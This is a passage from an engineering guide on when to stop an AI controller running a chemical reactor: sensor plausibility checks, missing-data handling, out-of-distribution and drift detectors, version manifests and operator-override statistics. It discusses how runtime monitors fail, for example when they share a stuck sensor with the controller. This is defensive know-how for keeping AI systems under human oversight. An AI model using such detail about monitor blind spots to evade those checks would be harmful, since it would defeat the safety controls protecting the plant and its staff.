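A limit on the rate of change catches the opposite fault, a reading that changes too fast. In the worst case considered so far, the reactor warms at 4 °C a minute, so a jump of 15 °C in one minute probably comes from a loose connection. An implausible jump should take control away from the AI controller, but software should never replace the reading with a less extreme one. Heating accelerates in a runaway, so a filter that discards fast rises and keeps the previous value, as many data-cleaning programs do, will also discard the evidence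 of a runaway.

### Comparing one sensor with others

The strongest check compares a reading with other measurements that depend on the same physical condition. The example reactor's coolant provides one. Suppose 100 kg of water flows through the jacket each minute, entering at 25 °C and leaving at 35 °C. Water takes up 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree it warms, so this flow carries away 7 kilowatts (kW) for each degree, or 70 kW in total. If the reactor wall transmits 1.4 kW for each degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant, the difference must be 50 °C. The coolant averages 30 °C, which puts the reactor at 80 °C:

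> reactor temperature ≈ average coolant temperature + heat removed ÷ heat transmitted per degree

Suppose the thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the water leaving the jacket warms by only 3 °C, to 38 °C. The coolant is then removing 91 kW, which requires the reactor to be 65 °C hotter than the coolant's average temperature. That average is 31.5 °C, so the reactor must be at about 96.5 °C, more than 16 °C above the thermometer reading.

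This calculation has errors too. Its result lags behind a fast change because the coolant takes time to respond. Deposits on the wall also reduce heat transfer. If they reduce it by 10% and nobody corrects the formula, the calculation gives 75 °C for a reactor at 80 °C. The check therefore has to allow a disagreement of more than 5 °C, perhaps 8 °C.

When the thermometer and flow meter disagree, either could be faulty, so the stop condition should keep the AI controller from acting on either reading until a technician has found the cause. A third independent measurement would let the plant continue operating by relying on the two that agree.

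The monitor that decides when to switch to the fallback needs these checks too. Al-Eryani points out that runtime assurance normally assumes that the monitor works from the true state of the system, or from an estimate whose random errors have a known rate. If the monitor and the AI controller rely on the same stuck thermometer, the monitor will leave the AI controller running until the interlock trips.

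### The Hatch shutdown

The usual example of a safety system treating missing data as a measurement is a 2008 shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The Washington Post (2008), in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, reported that an engineer had installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. Safety systems treated the lack of data as a drop in the cooling water and shut down Unit 2 for 48 hours. The newspaper also reported that technicians knew the business and control networks could communicate in both directions, but the engineer didn't know that restarting the computer would reset the control system's data.

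The water level in the reactor vessel really did fall, according to the plant's own notification from that day, which appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008). The reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater, the water that replaces what boils away as steam. It shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark, and the level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero. Emergency pumps started at 35 inches below zero and refilled the vessel, though the flow from one of the pump systems oscillated until operators took manual control. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below zero, so about 90 inches of water still covered it at the lowest point.

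Both accounts could be true if the reset gave false input to the controls that supply feedwater and the loss of feedwater then lowered the level. The notification cannot confirm this, because the plant filed it while still investigating the cause.

If that is what happened, the blank reading would have caused a real loss of water, which the safety system then had to deal with. The familiar story, in which the safety system shut down a healthy reactor because of a blank reading, would then be too reassuring. The shutdown was safe, since the emergency systems restored the water level well above the fuel, but the unit had been running at full power and lost two days of output. In either version, the original error was to treat missing data as a measured value. A control system that recognised the data as missing could have held its last output and raised an alarm.

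### What software puts in the gap

Engineers can configure a conventional control loop to leave the valve where it is and alert the operator when a reading is bad. A learned model has no such response unless its designers add one. For example, if the program that prepares its inputs replaces a missing reading with a number, a model that controls coolant flow will compute the flow as if that number were a measurement.

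The number used in place of a missing reading makes a large difference. Suppose the cable to the reactor thermometer fails when the reactor is at 80 °C, just as a more concentrated feed begins to warm it by 2 °C a minute. Five minutes later the reactor is at 90 °C.

| What fills the gap | Value after five minutes | Error | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 °C | 90 °C too low | The model may cut the coolant, as it would for a cold reactor |
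| Last good value | 80 °C | 10 °C too low, growing by 2 °C a minute | The model keeps the coolant flow near normal |
| Long-run average | 80 °C | 10 °C too low, growing by 2 °C a minute | As above, and the value never looks old because software computes it afresh each time |
| Estimate from the coolant | 84 to 90 °C | Up to 6 °C too low with 10% less heat through the wall, plus any lag | The model raises the coolant flow, though perhaps not enough |

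Zero is the worst value to act on, but it is also the easiest to detect, because the reactor is never at 0 °C in normal operation. The last good value and the average are harder to detect because both look normal, so a check on the value alone will pass them. For some inputs, zero can also be a normal reading, as with feed flow when the feed pump is off.

Designers can also give the model an extra input for each sensor, set to 1 when the reading is real and 0 when it is not, and train it on records with artificial gaps. The model can then learn to rely on other inputs when a reading is missing. This helps with random gaps. But sensors also fail during upsets, when heat, vibration or a power dip affects several of them, and training data with random gaps contains few examples of several sensors failing together.

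An estimate is defensible if it comes from working instruments that do not share the fault, and if engineers have measured its error during upsets as well as steady running. The coolant estimate would fail this test if the coolant had stopped flowing, because a trickle of water in the jacket is a poor guide to conditions in the vessel. The program should keep the quality flag at "uncertain" so that later steps do not treat the estimate as a measurement. The estimate also needs a time limit, after which the AI controller stops controlling the process even if nothing else has gone wrong.

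The time limit depends on how far the process can move unobserved. In the reactor, the coolant takes effect 5 minutes after the switch to the fallback begins. If the plant holds the last good value of 80 °C for *h* minutes while the temperature rises at 2 °C a minute, the reactor peaks at 80 + 2(*h* + 5) °C. To stay below the interlock's 100 °C, *h* has to be less than 5. At 4 °C a minute, the reactor reaches 100 °C even with an immediate switch to the fallback.

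A monitor can replace a missing reading with a range of possible values instead of a single substitute. Al-Eryani compares ways to handle measurements that fit several possible states. A monitor that assumes one of them may miss a danger, and one that interrupts the controller whenever the state is ambiguous will do so unnecessarily. A monitor that considers every possible state stays safe and interrupts only when at least one of them is near the safety boundary. His proof concerns mobile networks, but the idea is easy to apply to a reactor. If the reactor heats by at most 4 °C a minute, then three minutes after the last good reading it is somewhere between its coldest plausible temperature and 92 °C, so the monitor should act as if it were at 92 °C. The AI controller needs one number as input, and no choice of number is similarly safe.

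### Which inputs can the AI controller lose?

Applying the same calculation to each of the 40 inputs sorts them into those whose loss stops the AI controller immediately, those whose loss allows a timed hold, and those the controller can run without.

Reactor temperature belongs in the immediate-stop class because, at the worst-case heating rate, holding is unsafe for any length of time. The system should still wait for three missing readings in a row, so that a stray gap doesn't trigger a stop. That takes only 15 seconds if the thermometer sends a reading every 5 seconds instead of every minute. A second thermometer would help more, since it would also cover longer failures of the first.

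If the analyser that measures feed concentration stops updating, the controller can hold the last value for a limited time. Suppose the concentration is normally 20% and the reaction gives off heat in proportion to it. Each extra percentage point adds 3.5 kW, which eventually warms the reactor by about 2.8 °C if the coolant flow stays the same. If the concentration can drift by one point an hour and the plant can tolerate a 5 °C change from unmeasured drift, the last value can be held for about 1.8 hours. The real effect is larger because a warmer mixture reacts faster, so an hour would be a more sensible limit. The hold should end immediately if operators switch to a new feed tank, because the last value was measured on a different liquid.

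The AI controller can probably do without outdoor air temperature. The model might use it to save energy on hot or cold days, and replacing it with a fixed seasonal value would reduce efficiency slightly. Engineers should still test this on the model instead of assuming it from the physics. They can replay a year of records with the outdoor temperature set to its highest and then its lowest value, and measure how much the chosen coolant flow changes. A change of less than 2% would be harmless. If the flow changes by 20%, the model has learned to use the outdoor temperature as a proxy for something else, perhaps the temperature of the cooling water, and the input belongs in a stricter class. Engineers have to repeat the test after retraining, which can change the result.

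If each of 40 inputs drops out twice a year and any gap stops the AI controller, the result is 80 false stops a year. Sorting the inputs prevents most of them. Suppose a gap in 6 inputs still stops the controller at once, 14 have a timed hold that outlasts nine gaps in ten, and 20 are optional. The total falls to 12 + 2.8, or about 15 a year, without any new sensors. The controller also needs a limit on the number of simultaneous gaps, because losing five optional inputs in the same minute suggests a network fault that may soon affect the other 35.

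### True readings in an unfamiliar combination

The checks so far test whether a reading is correct, so they cannot detect correct readings that are unlike the model's training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

In *How constraint-aware models can make industrial operations safe and efficient*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a "safety wrapper" that predicts the result of each action the AI controller proposes and looks for a safer alternative if the result would break a limit. When a separate detector finds an out-of-distribution input, it calls in a supervisor, which can be a set of rules, a conventional controller, a safe stop or a person. The wrapper alone is not enough because, like the controller, it depends on assumptions about operating conditions that an unfamiliar input may violate. The institute gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a plant would still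 have to test the design.

Distance-based detectors measure how far a set of readings lies from the training data, allowing for how the readings normally vary together. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For two readings, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are their distances from their averages in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between them, it is:

> D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

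Suppose a warmer reactor gets more coolant in normal operation, with a correlation of 0.9 between temperature and flow. If both are two standard deviations above average, D² is 4.2. If the temperature is two above and the flow two below, which is the combination that matters most here, D² is 80. With normally distributed readings, only one healthy pair in a thousand exceeds 13.8. The detector therefore accepts the first pair and flags the second, although each of the four readings would pass a check on its own.

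Ensemble detectors use several models trained separately, for instance on different parts of the records, and measure how much their outputs differ. At 80 °C, where data are plentiful, five models might output flows of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 kg a minute. At 95 °C, where data are scarce, they might output 70, 90, 115, 140 and 160. The wide spread shows that the records do not determine the right flow. Close agreement is weaker evidence that a flow is right, because if all the records come from before the plant changed its catalyst, all five models may output the same wrong flow.

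Reconstruction detectors compress the 40 inputs into a few numbers and then rebuild all 40 from them. A model trained on normal records rebuilds the inputs accurately as long as they keep their usual relationships, so a large error means that a relationship has broken. If temperature, flow and feed all rise far beyond the training range but keep their usual proportions, the error may stay small and the detector can miss the change. A distance-based detector would catch it, so it makes sense to run both.

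### Setting the threshold

Each method produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be for an input to count as unfamiliar. They usually score normal records that were not used in training and choose a threshold that only a small fraction exceed, say one in a thousand. The example AI controller uses its inputs once every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year, so this threshold would cause about 35 false alarms a year.

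Reducing that to two a year requires a threshold that only one score in 17,520 exceeds. Six months of records contain, on average, only one score that high, and a threshold based on one score is little better than a guess. Collecting ten would take five years of normal records, and the plant would probably change in that time. The records also have to include start-ups, product changes and every season, or normal conditions such as the first hot day in July will look like faults.

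A less extreme threshold is tolerable if the response is graded. With a threshold that flags one score in a thousand, the check could reject a single action and keep the previous set-point for another 15 minutes, provided the temperature is steady. After several unfamiliar scores in a row, the fallback would take control. Most of the 35 false alarms a year would then cause one missed adjustment each.

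Engineers can estimate a detector's false alarm rate from records of normal operation, but to measure how many real cases it catches, they need recorded upsets, simulated faults or deliberate tests. The detection rate depends heavily on the size of the fault, so it means little unless that size is reported with it. If scores during normal operation follow a bell curve and the threshold allows one false alarm in a thousand, a fault that shifts the score by two standard deviations triggers the alarm only 14% of the time. A shift of four triggers it 82% of the time, and a shift of six almost always does.

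In a study of falsified measurements in mobile networks that Al-Eryani cites, a neural-network detector caught between 62% and 99% of them, depending on how far the values were from the real ones. For chemical processes, researchers often use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with about 50 recorded variables and a set of programmed faults. Some of these faults change the readings so little that standard statistical detectors raise barely more alarms than they do in normal operation. No detector can distinguish between two situations that produce identical readings, however much data it has.

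In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to plan a recovery after a fault detector raises an alarm. The agents propose new set-points or commands, which the system tests in a simulation of the plant and checks against the interlocks and operating limits using fixed rules. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a time limit, a safety fallback takes over. In simulations of a mixing unit and a stirred reactor, two small language models produced valid recovery decisions quickly enough for both processes.

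The fixed time limit is the most useful part of this design for a real plant, since planning uses up process safety time just as detection does. The simulation is a weaker safeguard when a sensor is faulty. It starts from plant data, so if a stuck thermometer reads 80 °C when the reactor is at 95 °C, a plan may pass the simulation even though it is wrong for the reactor's actual temperature. Vyas and colleagues warn that plausible but incorrect actions can be unsafe when agents cannot observe the whole process. It would be safer to let such agents plan only after the sensor checks have passed.

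### Drift

A single unfamiliar input usually follows a sudden change, such as a new feed or a failed pump. Drift is a slow change in which each reading looks normal but the relationship between readings shifts, as when deposits build up on the reactor wall. A detector that checks each set of readings separately is poorly suited to finding drift.

One way to detect drift is to compare the temperature the model predicts for each action with the actual temperature afterwards. Suppose the error normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and deposits then shift the average to 0.2 °C. An alarm that used to sound once in a thousand actions, or every ten days, would now sound about every two days. Operators could easily mistake the extra alarms for chance.

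A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects the shift much faster. After each action, the software measures the error in standard deviations, subtracts 0.25 and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. In a healthy plant, the subtraction tends to bring the total back toward zero. After the shift, the total grows by 0.25 per action on average, so an alarm set at 16 sounds after about 64 actions, or 16 hours. If the errors are independent, false alarms occur a little more than a year apart. In a real plant, successive errors tend to be similar, so engineers would have to set the alarm level by running the calculation on past records. A second total with the signs reversed detects drift in the other direction.

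Drift rarely requires an immediate stop. A shift of 0.2 °C does not endanger the reactor, so the plant can switch to the fallback at a convenient time and look for the cause. The switch still needs a deadline, because the AI controller is relying on relationships that no longer hold, and the error may be much larger at 95 °C than at 80 °C.

Retraining the model on recent data to correct for drift can make matters worse. If the thermometer has drifted until it reads 5 °C low, the AI controller has been holding the reactor at 85 °C while the records show 80 °C. Retraining on those records would build the error into the model, and the prediction errors would shrink back to normal. Detectors that continually update their definition of normal also follow the drift, so they never raise an alarm. Technicians should therefore check the instruments against a reference before anyone retrains the model,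 and the drift detector should keep a fixed set of records for comparison. Even after a sound retraining, nobody has yet tested the new model in control of the reactor.

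## Should a version mismatch stop the AI?

A version mismatch is any difference between the parts that engineers tested together and the parts now in the plant. Engineers may have retrained the model, or someone may have updated the program that prepares its inputs, renamed a sensor or fitted a different coolant pump, often without thinking of the AI controller. The sensor checks may miss the mismatch, because every reading can still be accurate.

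### What has to agree

Fermilab, the US particle-accelerator laboratory, treats each model as a package. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) describes a registry that records each package's data-preparation script, model, output-delivery scripts, monitoring scripts and software environment. Marking a package as deployed should activate all these elements together, so that a new model does not run with an old script. A chemical plant also needs to record its pumps and instruments, because they change too.

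| What must agree | A mismatch in the example reactor | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers the model has learned) | The computer restarts and loads last year's model | Fingerprint of the file |
| Preprocessing code and its constants | New scaling constants make 85 °C look like 80 °C | Fingerprint of the files |
| Sensor names and units | The reactor thermometer's name now belongs to another vessel | Comparison with the plant's instrument database |
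| Controller logic | The coolant loop now works in pounds a minute | Program version and settings, read from the controller |
| Operating limits | The limits still allow a flow that the new pump cannot deliver | Comparison of the values |
| Plant equipment | Technicians have fitted a smaller coolant pump | Serial numbers and maintenance records |
| A language-model agent's prompts, tools and stored notes | An updated tool writes set-points without the limit check | Fingerprint of the text and code |
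| The supplier's language-model version | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | A fixed version name and regular test questions |

The scaling constants are easy to overlook. Preprocessing code often subtracts the training average from each reading and divides by the standard deviation. If the old average was 80 °C and the new one is 85 °C, an old model with the new constants will treat a reactor at 85 °C as if it were at 80 °C.

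Version changes are harder to detect in language-model agents. A plant can't fingerprint a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so it has to replay recorded situations and check whether the commands have changed. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so a single different answer is weak evidence of a change and the plant has to repeat each test. An agent that saves notes for later use also changes its own configuration each time it writes a note. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends reviewing and versioning releases of an agent's tools and skills, partly to keep unreviewed notes from silently changing its behaviour.

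### Two wrong commands that look right

Suppose technicians replace the coolant loop's electronics with a unit that uses pounds per minute. The AI controller sends a set-point of 100, meaning kilograms per minute. The loop delivers 100 pounds (about 45 kg) per minute, and the operator's screen also shows 100. The smaller flow has to carry away the same 70 kW, so the water warms by 22 °C instead of 10 °C. Its average temperature rises from 30 °C to 36 °C, and the reactor settles at about 86 °C or somewhat higher.

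The command is within its limits and the loop appears to carry it out perfectly. The error begins as soon as the new unit starts, without any new command, because the existing set-point of 100 now represents a different flow. Switching to the fallback may not help much either, because a fixed high flow of 200 would pass through the same loop and deliver only 91 kg a minute, less than the normal flow. The fallback's settings therefore belong on the list too.

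A changed instrument name can do more harm. Suppose a project adds a second reactor and renumbers the instruments, and the name T-204 moves from the example reactor's thermometer to one on the new vessel, which stays at 80 °C. The AI controller receives readings from the wrong vessel, but they are fresh, accurate and flagged as good quality. If the example reactor warms by 2 °C a minute, the model keeps the coolant flow near normal and the interlock acts after ten minutes. The comparison with the coolant temperatures could reveal the error after about four minutes, when the gap reaches 8 °C. Checking the name against the instrument database would reveal it before the AI controller took over.

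Names are unreliable in real plants too. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an advisory system that the turbine maker GE Vernova installed at two gas power plants. Labels on the printed logic diagrams did not consistently match the internal signal names, and in one controller the same name for a block of logic appeared in more than 150 places. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports a related problem with an AI programming assistant on a small sorting plant. People had to explain the physical layout to the model because the signal list and labels did not convey what the signals meant. For each input, the list should therefore give the device, location, unit and range as well as the name.

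### The approved manifest

A manifest is a list of every part in the tested set, with the version or value that engineers approved. For files it uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the contents. Changing a single digit in a file of model weights produces a completely different hash. The check then works as follows:

1. Engineers test the complete set together, record it in the manifest and sign the manifest digitally, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
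2. When the AI controller starts, a separate program calculates the hashes again and reads the current units, limits and controller versions. The AI controller can't send commands unless everything matches.
3. The program repeats the check just before an operator gives the AI controller authority, since days may have passed since start-up.
4. Any change to a file, instrument or controller triggers another check. A regular check, for example before each 15-minute action, looks for changes that nobody reported.
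5. If anything disagrees, the program refuses or withdraws authority and names the part that differs. The fallback runs the process while engineers either restore the last approved set or test and approve the new one.

The program should run outside the AI controller's own software, for the same reason as the watchdog. It also has to check what is running, because a correct file on the disk doesn't prove that the computer has loaded it. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), a framework for AI on industrial computers, calls for checking, on the target machine, that the model runs on the intended processor and at the intended numerical precision. Storing a coolant flow between 0 and 200 kg a minute as an 8-bit number allows only 256 values, about 0.8 kg apart. The rounding error is small, but similar errors at every stage inside the model could add up.

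The manifest also provides a history. In the opinion piece *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, Foster (2026) asks plants to record which model they deployed, when, who deployed it, its training data and its settings. Fu and Gabriel apply the same discipline to control logic by rebuilding their whole map of the logic from a new export after each configuration change, so the map never mixes records from two revisions.

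### A matching hash does not prove fitness

Engineers can use a hash to confirm that the model is the one they approved in March, but not that it still suits the plant in October, after deposits have built up on the reactor wall or the catalyst has changed.

Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe learned controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-parts factories since 2023. The system retrains the models for each product 3.2 times a quarter on average. Equipment or process changes trigger 68% of those retrainings, or nearly nine a year for each product. Before each of these, the installed model's hash would presumably still have matched, because the model file had not changed when the plant did.

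Retraining does not always solve the problem, since only 78% of the retrained models passed their tests on recorded production runs. Conventional control takes over during the transition between models. The figures come from the company's internal dashboards and have had no outside audit. They cover only polymer processing, so a model controlling a chemical reactor may need retraining much less often.

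Process plants already have a procedure, called management of change, in which engineers assess each equipment change before anyone makes it. To extend it to models, engineers would check whether each proposed change affects anything in the manifest. If it does, the approval lapses until they have tested the set again.

Plants usually exempt like-for-like replacements from this procedure, but even those can change how a learned model runs the process. Suppose the old reactor thermometer always read 2 °C too high, so the mixture was at 78 °C when the reading was 80 °C. If an accurate thermometer with the same part number replaced it, the AI controller would run the reactor 2 °C warmer than before. A manifest that lists part numbers would still match, but one that lists serial numbers would show a mismatch and at least prompt a test.

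That test can begin with a replay of recent records. Gu and colleagues require a retrained model to beat the existing one and meet fixed minimum scores. Foster recommends trying a new model on a small part of the real system first, a common practice at software companies with thousands of servers. The example plant has only one reactor, so it could instead let the new model calculate commands for a week without sending them, and then let it set the coolant flow only within 5% of the fallback's value.

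### Triton, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

None of the best-known version failures involved an AI controller, and only Triton concerned industrial control. During this 2017 cyberattack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, some controllers in the safety instrumented system shut the process down. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that they did so because application code in redundant processing units failed a validation check. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US defence document, adds that the shutdown prompted the investigation that uncovered the malware. The shutdown interrupted production, but it also kept the plant from running with protection that might no longer have worked.

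On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software for office computers and servers crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of one detection feature specified 21 inputs, while the code supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because the tests and early updates accepted any value in the 21st field and the software never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing input. A validation program had approved the update, but it was written on the assumption that the code would supply all 21 inputs.

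CrowdStrike now compares the two numbers both when it builds the software and when the software runs, and it releases such updates in stages. The AI controller in the example needs a similar check on its 40 inputs. If technicians remove one sensor and the preprocessing code closes the gap, every later reading moves up one place, and the model may treat a pressure as a temperature. Counting the inputs would catch that. But if technicians also add a sensor, the count is still 40, so the check has to compare names and order too.

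In 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, failed to copy new trading code to one of the firm's eight servers, the US securities regulator, the SEC, found (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function Knight had abandoned. Seven servers handled the flag correctly, but the eighth ran the abandoned function, which kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

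Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. An AI controller therefore has to lose its authority automatically when versions don't match, because a message can go unread.

### Returning to the last approved set

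Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers also began to run the abandoned function. The old code had been harmless only while nobody used the flag. A rollback therefore has to restore all the parts that depend on each other, and engineers should do it while the fallback is running the process.

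Some parts of a plant can't be rolled back. If a smaller replacement coolant pump caused the mismatch, last month's model, limits and preprocessing code are all based on the old pump, which has been scrapped. The last approved set can't be fully restored, so the AI controller has to stay off until engineers have approved a new set.

Backups can also be incomplete or wrong. SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, warns that ordinary computer backups often leave out alarm set-points and the tables that link sensor names to stored data. Someone may also have altered the backup earlier, so a system that matches it is not necessarily correct. The publication recommends keeping separate baseline hashes of controller programs and having engineers validate the process configuration before production restarts. A restored AI controller should go through the same manifest check as a new one, and passing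 does not by itself authorize it to resume.

### Should every mismatch stop the AI controller?

The argument for stopping on any mismatch is that people are bad at predicting which ones are harmless. CrowdStrike's extra input caused no trouble for five months, and an engineer who noticed it in March could reasonably have called it a documentation error. A strict rule does not depend on that judgement. It also catches errors that trigger no other alarm, such as the pounds-a-minute loop.

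The argument against stopping the AI is the number of false stops it would cause. Suppose the manifest has 60 entries, each legitimately changes twice a year, and engineers forget to update the manifest one time in ten. The plant would then have 12 unnecessary stops a year. With the durations assumed earlier, it would spend one day a year on the fallback, or lose six days of production if each mismatch trips the process. The Hatch shutdown also began with a software update, although missing data rather than a version check seems to have caused it.

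This calculation leaves out other ways a strict rule can fail. One security update to a common operating system could switch every AI controller on a site to its fallback on the same night, leaving a few operators to supervise all of them. Engineers might delay security updates to avoid this. They might also let software generate a new manifest after every update, but then the check would always pass and provide no protection.

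A sensible middle course is to treat start-up and operation differently. Any mismatch should prevent the AI controller from starting, because the fallback is already running the process, so a delay only reduces efficiency somewhat and gives engineers time to find the cause. During operation, the response should depend on whether the mismatch can change a command or its effect in the plant.

| Mismatch found during operation | Can it change a command or its effect? | Response |
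|---|---|---|
| Model weights, scaling constants, sensor names or units | Yes | Switch to the fallback at once |
| Coolant loop settings or coolant pump | Yes, including the fallback's commands | Switch to a fallback that does not depend on the changed part, such as a fixed valve position for changed loop settings |
| Operating-system update or mathematical library | Possibly | Hold the last set-point and test before the next action |
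| Monitoring program | No, but it may fail to stop a bad one | Switch to the fallback until the monitor matches |
| Report layout or user manual | No | Notify engineers and set a deadline for correction |

For uncertain cases, the plant can run recorded inputs through the changed software and compare its commands with those of the approved version. If each calculation takes a tenth of a second, the 15 minutes between actions are enough for 9,000 calculations. The AI controller can continue if no command differs by more than, say, 0.5 kg a minute. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Because the coolant flow stays fixed during the test, the process must be steady.

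The replay can only reveal faults that its recorded cases trigger. CrowdStrike's software passed its tests because none of them made it read the 21st input. The recorded cases should therefore vary every input and include upsets as well as normal running. Any unclassified part should count as able to change a command, which gives engineers a reason to classify it before an update stops the AI controller.

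## When do operator overrides show that the AI should be stopped?

An AI controller can have accurate inputs and the right version of every file and still choose coolant flows that operators think are wrong. When an operator overrides one of those flows, the override is a command to the plant and also evidence about the controller.

An operator's override has to take effect at once, with no form to fill in first, because the operator may have noticed something that none of the 40 inputs measures. It also has to stay in effect. The AI controller in the example reactor writes a new set-point every 15 minutes, so an operator who raises the coolant flow at 10:14 could lose the correction at 10:15. The plant needs a hold that blocks the AI controller's writes until the operator releases it. Joo and Kim (2026, *Narrow and Deep*) built a similar check for recent human commands into an AI agent for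 an air-handling plant.

A single override is weak evidence that the AI controller should be stopped, because the operator may be mistaken or may know about an urgent order that isn't in the controller's data. A rising override rate is stronger evidence, but it takes hours or days to show, and the reactor can reach its danger point in 15 minutes. An override-rate trigger therefore can't replace the faster triggers, but it is useful for finding an AI controller whose performance has worsened without a dramatic failure.

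### What to count

The rate needs a denominator:

> override rate = actions that operators replaced or rejected ÷ actions that the AI controller issued

The example AI controller issues 96 actions in a full day. If it runs for only 12 hours and operators override two of its 48 actions, the override rate is 4.2%. Dividing by 96 instead would halve that rate. An operator who adjusts the same flow three times in ten minutes is probably correcting one action, so the plant should count one override.

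The reason for an override also matters. Raising the coolant flow because the reactor is heating up too fast is a safety override. A quality override corrects conditions that would spoil the product, and a production override might speed up the reaction to finish an urgent order. Some operators like to run the reactor 2 °C cooler, which is a preference and is weak evidence of a problem with the AI controller. Operators can pick the reason from a short list once the override has taken effect. Engineers should compare a sample of the answers with the temperature records, since operators may pick "preference" because it probably leads to the fewest questions.

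Safety overrides need a separate, lower threshold. If they normally happen once every 50 days, two will fall within seven days of each other by chance only about once a year, so two in a week is a reasonable trigger.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that control systems log manual interventions but companies rarely analyse them.

### How much of the time is the controller on?

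Advanced process control, a related technology, is model-based software that adjusts the set-points of several loops together. Process plants have long judged it by its service factor, the percentage of time that operators leave it on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites an average of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants.

A high service factor doesn't show that the software is doing anything useful. Applications often stay on while performing badly, according to Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*. Boder, a consultant, describes how this happens in *Switching off*. He was called to an oil refinery where an optimiser had stood idle for some time. Over the years, the operators had narrowed the limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser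 had almost nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

The override rate can also be low because the AI has little control. Suppose operators of the example reactor restrict the AI controller to flows between 98 and 102 kg a minute. The controller stays on all day and nobody needs to override it, but it controls almost nothing. The plant should therefore also record every change to the limits.

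In his Control Engineering article, Allan Kern proposes counting loop interventions per hour, meaning every change operators make to a set-point, an output or a control mode. This count would also include the changes operators make around the AI controller. But a sticking valve can raise it as easily as a bad model can. Kern sells control technology himself, and he doesn't suggest what rate would be acceptable.

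### A threshold for one day

Suppose operators of the reactor normally override 2% of actions. The expected count is then 96 × 0.02 = 1.92 a day. If overrides occur independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *n* overrides in a day, where μ is the expected count:

> P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ ÷ n!

If the expected number of overrides a day is μ = 1.92, the probability of seven or more in a day is 0.0036. A plant that counts overrides once a day and stops the AI controller at seven would have about 1.3 false stops a year (365 × 0.0036). If the override rate rises to 10%, the expected count is 9.6, and the chance of reaching seven in a day is 84%.

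| Overrides in a day that stop the AI controller | False stops a year | Chance of catching a rise to 10% within a day | Chance of catching a rise to 4% within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 96% | 34% |
| 6 | 5 | 92% | 19% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 84% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 74% | 4% |

A threshold of seven overrides looks like a fair compromise for detecting a large, sudden rise. The plant could react sooner by counting overrides over the latest 24 hours and updating the count after every action, but checking so many overlapping periods would cause roughly five false stops a year at the same threshold.

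### A cumulative sum for slower changes

The daily threshold is slow to detect a small rise in the override rate. If the rate doubles to 4%, the trigger has a 9% chance of firing on any one day, so it takes more than ten days on average. Lowering the threshold to five would detect the rise sooner but cause 17 false stops a year.

The CUSUM that detects drift in a model's predictions also works for overrides, because it keeps the evidence from earlier days. At the end of each day, the software calculates:

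> new sum = max(0, old sum + x − k)

Here *x* is the day's number of overrides and *k* is an allowance set somewhere between the normal count and the count that the plant wants to detect. The AI controller stops when the sum reaches an alarm level, *h*. If μ₀ is the normal count and μ₁ the raised one, the most efficient allowance for Poisson counts is:

> k = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ ln(μ₁ ÷ μ₀)

For a rise from 1.92 to 4.4 overrides a day, *k* is 3. Suppose the plant sets *h* at 5 and the counts on five successive days are 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4. The sums on those days are 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the AI controller stops on the fifth day, although no day's count came near seven.

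With these settings, the test causes about 1.4 false stops a year, close to the daily threshold's figure, but it detects a rise to 4% in about six days on average. It is a little slower than the daily threshold to detect a sudden rise. Starting from zero, the sum can reach 5 on the first day only if operators override at least eight actions, which happens 74% of the time when the override rate is 10%. A plant can run both tests if it accepts up to 2.7 false stops a year.

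### Disturbances, shifts and the off switch

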